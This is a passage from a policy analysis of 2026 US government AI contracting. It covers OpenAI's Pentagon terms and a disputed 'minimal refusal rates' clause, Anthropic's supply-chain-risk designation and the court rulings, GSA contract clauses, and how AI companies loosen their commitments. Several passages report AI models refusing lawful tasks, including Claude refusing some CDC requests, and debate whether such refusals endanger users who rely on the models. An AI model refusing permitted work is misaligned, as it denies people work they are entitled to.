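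OpenAI's cleared engineers who work with the military have two jobs that can conflict. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard because they can see how the military uses its system. They also help the military get what it wants, and they will bring its requests back to OpenAI. Which job takes priority may depend on whether their managers judge them by the problems they report or by how satisfied the commanders are.

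The February amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents. The government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this does not show that they have no oversight.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most disputed wording in the documents is in P00003. This version lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* sets out the evidence on whether OpenAI accepted this.

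The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. The 6 February document shows OpenAI agreeing to a version with the same number. When the reporters asked whether the text with the clause was final, the government's lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the text was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without saying when.

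OpenAI says it never agreed to such language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the text was an earlier draft by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, since it would also be true if a signed contract had contained the phrase and was later replaced. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

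Nobody now disputes that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but it is unresolved whether OpenAI signed it. The government's promise to release the right document counts in OpenAI's favour, because a false denial could then be exposed. But the release may not settle the question. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on Mission Models, and the government redacted all the text beneath it.

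The request is less sinister than it may sound, because a military that may lawfully carry out drone strikes has little use for a tool that refuses to help with them, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean little or no safeguards. It could also mean that the model stops refusing a specified set of lawful tasks. The released text doesn't define "minimal", so an official could have relied on either reading. Three weeks after the date on the signed document, OpenAI told the public that it was not giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off". That statement is hard to reconcile with the clause if Khlaaf's reading is correct.

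### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

An any-lawful-use clause lets the buyer use a system for anything the law allows, overriding the supplier's use restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such clauses department policy on 9 January 2026. In its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) explained that the department would now hold AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, instead of a higher standard of its own.

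A clause of this kind may affect how the model behaves. Mowshowitz reports that both sides in the 2026 negotiations believed such a clause would forbid a supplier from deliberately building its safeguards to refuse lawful requests, though he adds that they may have been wrong about the law. If they were right, a company that signs has to remove some refusals from its model, regardless of its published policies.

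The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the country cannot leave the rules of its military to one private company. In June 2026 President Trump wrote this into national policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers. Some critics of the Pentagon share the underlying worry, including Khlaaf, who objected to corporations making decisions in war that are the state's responsibility.

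Opponents answer that the law was written before this technology existed, so "lawful" permits too much. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, gave Fortune (2026) the standard example. American agencies may legally buy personal information from data brokers. An AI system can read all of it, which people never could, and this may amount to mass surveillance without anyone breaking a law. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) added in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons.

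The relevant law also includes rules that the buyer writes. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The president's June memorandum told Hegseth to revise it within 90 days. If a contract permits whatever department policy permits, the uses it allows can therefore change without an amendment to the contract.

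The government's case is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against limits that both sides agree in advance, because the Pentagon had accepted such limits from Anthropic the year before. Mowshowitz says they are normal in defence contracts. A company that declines to sell a service for one purpose has not overruled an elected government, which can buy elsewhere or build its own. That argument fails if only one company has an adequate product, and in February 2026 Claude was the only language model running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

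A supplier's restrictions are a poor substitute for law because the company can drop them when it likes and voters have no say. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, made this point about his own employer, writing that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, and that democratic processes should close the gaps before those agencies get access.

### OpenAI's February terms and the March revision

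Fortune reported that on Friday 27 February Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", layers of technical safeguards around the model. He announced a deal hours later. Anthropic had just refused similar terms, and the Pentagon was ending its work with the company.

OpenAI published parts of its contract the next day, along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Its staff publicly questioned the deal and some customers switched to Claude, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On Monday the company announced additional wording for the contract.

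| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Added on 2 March | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance | Surveillance that is incidental |
| Data bought from brokers | No mention | No deliberate tracking of Americans with such data | Bulk analysis that singles nobody out |
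| Autonomous weapons | The system will not direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control | Nothing | The department can change its policy |
| Intelligence agencies | Must follow surveillance law and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The department says agencies such as the NSA will not use the services without a new agreement | OpenAI quotes no contract text for this |

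The March wording was an improvement because it dealt directly with Jain's example. The revision also shows that employees and customers can change a company's position within three days, even after it has signed an agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the new wording, because the Pentagon could analyse a large commercial data set for some other reason, learn a great deal about Americans, and argue that it had not set out to. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow incidental surveillance of this kind.

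The Pentagon and Anthropic had already disagreed over small qualifiers in their talks. According to Emil Michael, the department offered to ensure human oversight of autonomous systems and keep the ability to override them "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the department decide that no oversight was appropriate.

OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but its published contract does so only where existing rules already require human control. OpenAI argues that later changes to those rules will not loosen the contract, because it refers to them as they stood in February 2026. In the published paragraphs, however, the only dated reference to weapons policy is in a sentence about testing.

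To close the gap, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and off the weapons themselves, runs its own safeguards, and can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. These measures probably protect better than contract wording, as long as OpenAI keeps control of them. The June memorandum puts that control in question, because the president told agencies to eliminate companies' ability to prevent use unless the government has approved the arrangement. OpenAI has that ability if its classifiers can block a military user. Warren asked in July whether OpenAI's terms were still those of February.

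### Eight suppliers on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from eight companies on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. The first announcement named seven, and Oracle joined the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, officials said they wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier and that 1.3 million of the department's people had used its general AI platform within five months.

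Having eight suppliers gives the Pentagon a sound defence against the problem it had with Claude in February. It also weakens the bargaining position of any company that wants restrictions, because the Pentagon can turn to seven others. Warren cited a press report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. But replacing a supplier is slow, so a company whose system is already part of military operations keeps some bargaining power even when the customer wants to leave. Eight months after the break, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute for Anthropic's models.

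It is hard to say whether any of the eight companies compromised itself by signing. OpenAI published its restrictions and the main relevant contract paragraphs, so outsiders can compare them and debate the difference. Warren complained that the Pentagon had given almost no details of the eight agreements, and asked whether all the companies had the same terms. If a company's public policy forbids a use that its secret contract allows, it has misled its other customers and its staff, even if the use is lawful and the military has good reasons for it.

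### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies buy much of their AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body. In September 2026 the GSA announced discounted access to ChatGPT, with agencies paying for what they use. It has been renewing such agreements as its earlier introductory offers expire.

The General Services Administration (GSA) also wrote a standard clause for language models, which took effect for new solicitations on 19 October. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is a material part of the purchase and takes in or produces government data. Suppliers keep ownership of their models but must protect that data, report security incidents and oversee their subcontractors. They must also give notice of changes to the model and plan for the end of the contract (Legal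 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). These duties mostly concern the government's information and give companies little direction on what to research.

A presidential order on "woke AI" and the budget office's guidance of December 2025 also require language models bought by civilian and military agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the Pentagon's version, from October 2026. Officials may ask how a company trained and moderated its model, and the company has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. A buyer is entitled to demand accuracy, but neutrality is harder to define. Officials who decide which outputs break the rule could influence the answers that other customers receive, since a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model than to maintain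 two.

The GSA drafted its clause much more openly than the Pentagon negotiated its agreements. It published a first proposal in March 2026 and a revision in the Federal Register in June, then narrowed the final text after suppliers objected. The suppliers benefited from this process, but everyone else could also read the drafts and object. The Pentagon cannot publish everything about systems on classified networks, but it could publish the clauses on permitted uses, as OpenAI did with several of its own the day after signing.

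## How governments penalise AI companies that refuse their terms

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying from it, but the supplier keeps its other customers. American law also lets officials exclude a supplier, which bars other companies from using its products in their government work. If officials exclude Anthropic, a software firm that has built a product on Claude may have to rebuild it to keep a Pentagon contract, even though the firm has no part in the dispute.

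The Pentagon penalised Anthropic in March 2026 for refusing its terms. Anthropic estimated that full exclusion would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company had reason to estimate high, but the loss would clearly have been many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

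### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout that time Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its use restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

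On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

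Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and officials then gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to its brief in the section 4713 case, Anthropic received notice on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

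### How far the exclusion reaches

A standard contract clause bars contractors from using an excluded product in performing a government contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises cases where it is unclear whether the clause applies, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or software with Claude inside it that a firm's staff use for all their clients. Some contractors may remove everything Anthropic makes because that is easier than working out which uses the clause covers.

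In court, the government claimed much less power than Hegseth had claimed on social media. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, and even to use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. They also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban by late August, and the California judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire firms that ignored it.

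Customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency covered by the president's order but not by the Pentagon's designation. As of October, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors were instead acting on letters, requests for certificates and their own caution.

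### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. By law, challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The challenge to the other designation went to Lin's trial court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
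| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |

The government could keep Anthropic out by winning only one of the cases. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

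Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about its contract. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority read section 4713 as not requiring a bad motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating how the product works. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Because motive did not matter under its reading, the majority could uphold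 the designation without contradicting Lin.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the hostile verbs before it and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials designate any contractor that enforces restrictions they dislike, even if the restrictions are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

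Both readings of the wording are reasonable. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests it did not require malice for the others. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate limit on a product, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" add very little, since anyone who did either would also be manipulating the product. Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

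The courts also disagreed about whether a supplier's ability to change a model is a risk in itself. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. Lin concluded that many suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

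Anthropic limits Claude through both contract terms and training, which is part of the difficulty. In the Pentagon's version, the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were only contract terms, which Anthropic could not technically enforce. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow certain values, and an installed model keeps that training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic dealt with the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority counted past refusals in the government's favour, while Lin noted that the agency had not been using the version built for government.

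On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts seldom grant such petitions, but Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's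 *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The danger of a tool that may refuse

A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work, because people may die if it refuses a lawful request halfway through. Nobody can renegotiate a contract during a battle, and no army could sensibly call a company in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to do this.

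An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object to a future one.

Anthropic's own warnings help the government's case. The company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous warfare because it did not trust the model with it. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer who already finds a system unpredictable has good reason to object if the manufacturer also trains it to decline some tasks.

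Ending the contract would not have removed Claude from the products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Hegseth could remove Claude entirely rather than check every system, which would be slow and expensive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The country was at war with Iran when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys vital technology in wartime.

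Michael also made a weaker argument to CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and asking who was in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". But RedState, a conservative news site, reports that Anthropic did allow Claude to be used for weapons development.

### Reasons written after the decision

The need for reliable tools would justify keeping Claude out of weapons, and probably out of any system that commanders rely on in battle. It does not obviously explain the rest of what the government did. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, all filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Lin's order contains the fullest evidence that officials chose the penalty first and found the reasons later:

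- Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on the Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on the Tuesday.
- Pentagon rules required that assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who wrote it, was also negotiating the contract.
- Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
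- The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
- The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and Lin found no sign that he had considered any.

The Pentagon also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, and officials discussed with Anthropic how the government might use Mythos, the company's new model with unusual hacking ability. Officials who feared sabotage would probably have avoided working with the company. But the continued use also fits the government's account, because a military that depends on a tool cannot stop using it immediately.

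The D.C. Circuit majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's speech. It pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential. This is a good account of what caused the break, since Hegseth had named the term and the deadline in advance, but it does little to justify the severity of the penalty. A need for reliability in battle does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy Claude for its payroll.

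### The June withdrawal order and the voluntary framework

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This affected Anthropic's ordinary customers too. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the online journal Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will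 probably treat a voluntary request as an instruction.

The June order looks like a second punishment for February's refusal, but the timing alone does not prove it. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so they may have been worried about powerful models in general. Governments have good reason to examine such models before the public gets them. But a licensing law would normally include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration would not release information about its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are judging a model's dangers or its maker's willingness to cooperate.

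### Who changed course

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Pentagon business, so the ultimatum did not compromise it. The earlier private talks are less clear, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in them and probably would not have done so unprompted. But those concessions look more like ordinary bargaining than compromise, because Anthropic had long sold to the military and had never claimed to oppose doing so.

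Anthropic could bear the losses from refusing because it had many other customers and Lin's injunction held back much of the damage from March onwards. In November it went public at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the designation had stigmatised the company, because investors already valued it so highly. Lin thought the injunction explained why Anthropic had not suffered more. A start-up that earned half its income from defence contractors might have failed before any court ruled.

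OpenAI and seven other companies have since agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but this does not show that the penalty changed their positions. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so some of them would probably have signed anyway. Like a company that funds sympathetic researchers, the government can get what it wants just by choosing those who already agree with it, and the restrictions then disappear from military systems even if no company has abandoned its principles.

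### Companies that never face an ultimatum

Other AI companies now know the possible consequences of refusing. Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Some may avoid disputes altogether. A lawyer drafting terms for a young AI company may leave out a use restriction because it could count as a supply chain risk, and the public would not learn that the company had considered one.

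The restriction does not have to concern weapons either. National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, officials could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who do not pay or send out updates. They are unlikely to do this to a supplier they like, but such a broad power lets them choose whom to penalise.

Most of the evidence for this wider effect is predictions by people and groups that sided with Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate. There is also some evidence against such an effect. Employees of OpenAI and Google openly filed briefs for Anthropic in a personal capacity, and OpenAI got the Pentagon to agree to tighter wording on surveillance three days after Hegseth's announcement.

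Researchers could look for the effect by comparing the use policies that AI companies published before and after February 2026. A fall in military restrictions alone would not prove it, because companies might have changed their minds about military work for other reasons. Suppliers that do not sell to the American government would be a useful comparison because they followed the same public debate but had no federal contracts to lose. If restrictions disappeared mainly among companies that sell to the government or hope to, fear of exclusion would be a likely cause.

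## How organisations drift from their commitments

An AI company may drop a restriction without a threat from any government. This organisational drift is harder to document than an ultimatum because nobody has to write a demand or set a deadline. The best evidence is often the commitment's old and new wording, with the date of each change.

Sociologists and safety researchers studied organisational drift long before AI companies existed. Their explanations overlap but differ on the causes, so each can be wrong for a different reason.

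### Four explanations of drift

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. NASA's engineers had known for years that the gas was damaging these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. When a flight came back with a scorched seal, engineers analysed the damage, explained why the seal had still held, and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. After that, they saw only worse damage as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

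In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described people at work as free to choose their methods within three limits: the cost that would bankrupt the organisation, the workload that staff will accept, and the point at which the work stops being safe. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to reduce their workload, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. Nobody can see exactly where that limit is. A well-designed plant has several layers of protection, so a worker who skips one usually notices no effect.

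Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied power in the American South. To win local support, the agency gave established farm organisations and agricultural colleges a say in its farm programme. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to avert a threat from them. The agency got its support, but the programme came to favour the better-off farmers whom these groups represented. The agency also sided with these groups against another federal agency that was helping poor farmers.

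An organisation that both trades and serves a social purpose can come to neglect the purpose, which management scholars call "mission drift". *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) traces this risk to the difference between the customers who pay and the people the organisation exists to help. A lender founded to serve the very poor, for example, can cut its costs by making fewer, larger loans to people who are less poor. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) found that higher profits did go with larger loans, but that the average loan had not grown across the industry, so mission drift isn't inevitable even where the incentive is strong.

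| Explanation | What it predicts for an AI company | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff record each exception properly, and the accepted limit moves whenever an exception causes no harm | Staff knew they were breaking a rule and hid it, or limits tightened after near misses |
| Pressure towards the safety limit | Commitments loosen fastest when rivals are close or money is short | Companies without close rivals loosen theirs just as fast |
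| Co-optation | Policy moves towards a group's interests after its members gain a formal role | The policy changed before they arrived |
| Mission drift | Commitments that cost revenue go first | Expensive commitments last as long as cheap ones |

### How small chances add up

Suppose a company makes a series of decisions that could each loosen the same commitment, such as whether to accept a customer or shorten a test. If each decision has an independent chance p of loosening it, the chance that at least one of n decisions does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 4% and one decision a month, the chance over a year is 39%.

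Companies can also restore a commitment. Let p be the chance that a decision loosens an intact commitment, r the chance that a decision restores a loose one, and x the share of time the commitment is loose in the long run. Loosenings and restorations eventually balance, so (1 − x)p = xr, which gives x = p/(p + r). If p is 4% and r is 1%, the commitment will eventually be loose 80% of the time. If it starts intact, the chance that it is loose is 37% after twelve decisions and 74% after fifty.

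The long-run share depends only on the ratio of p, the chance of loosening, to r, the chance of restoration. Halving p or doubling r therefore reduces the share from 80% to 67%. Doubling r may be easier, because a manager who would never refuse an urgent request might happily restore the rule six months later if somebody raised the matter.

Real decisions are not independent, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. An exception that caused no harm becomes a precedent, as it did at NASA, and raises p for the next decision. Staff who object may leave, which raises p again. Bad publicity can lower p for a while by making managers cautious.

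Pressure also tends to affect many decisions at once. Suppose that half of all years are calm, with no chance of loosening, and that p is 8% in the other half, which are pressured. p still averages 4%, but the chance of at least one loosening in a given year falls from 39% to 32%, because the loosenings are concentrated in the pressured years. In a pressured year the chance is 63%. Judging this company by a calm year would badly underestimate the risk.

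### Three policies before and after

Nobody seems to have measured p or r for an AI company. But several companies have published dated versions of their policies, which outsiders can compare.

| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No weapons whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards |
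| New wording | No use of the service to "harm yourself or others", with weapons as an example | "Appropriate human oversight", and respect for international law and human rights | Some safeguards whatever rivals do, and stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Main reason given | Clarity, and room for national security work | Competition for leadership in AI, which democracies should win | A company that pauses alone may make the world less safe |
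| How the public learned | A journalist noticed | Google announced new principles, and journalists pointed out what was missing | Anthropic announced it and explained why |

OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January 2024, as part of a larger rewrite. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The change had mostly gone unnoticed until then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the new wording covered all military use. He later said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. OpenAI also told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the old ban allowed such work.

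That was a problem, since a tool that finds flaws in open-source software helps everyone who uses the software. OpenAI could have solved it by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it removed the whole prohibited category instead. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support much of the infrastructure around them, including command and control. Two years later OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that bar them from directing autonomous weapons only where existing rules already require human control.

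Co-optation does not explain the first of these steps, because Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, five months after the company changed its policy. The prospect of new customers is a more likely explanation, as the mission drift theory would predict, though the defensive work was also a good reason.

Google made its weapons pledge in June 2018, as part of a list of AI applications it would not pursue. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without that list. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the new approach in a blog post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security, but they did not mention that the pledge had been removed. Google also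 added a note to its 2018 announcement saying that it had updated the principles, but readers had to compare the two versions to find out what had changed.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, in small steps before making a large change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, from September 2023, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models got too far ahead of its safety procedures. Anthropic could relax this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

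In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this change was in a footnote. Anthropic did not include it in the changelog's list of the October 2024 version's most notable changes.

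Anthropic also changed two requirements when they were about to take effect. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it decided that security at that level need not stop sophisticated insiders, explaining that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk. On 10 February 2026, according to the policy's update page, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a formal case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one.

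Rasmussen's theory predicts changes of this kind, because a rule creates pressure only once following it becomes a burden. But companies also learn what a rule requires only when they try to follow it. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by its new models whether or not they had crossed the threshold, and it published one on 10 February.

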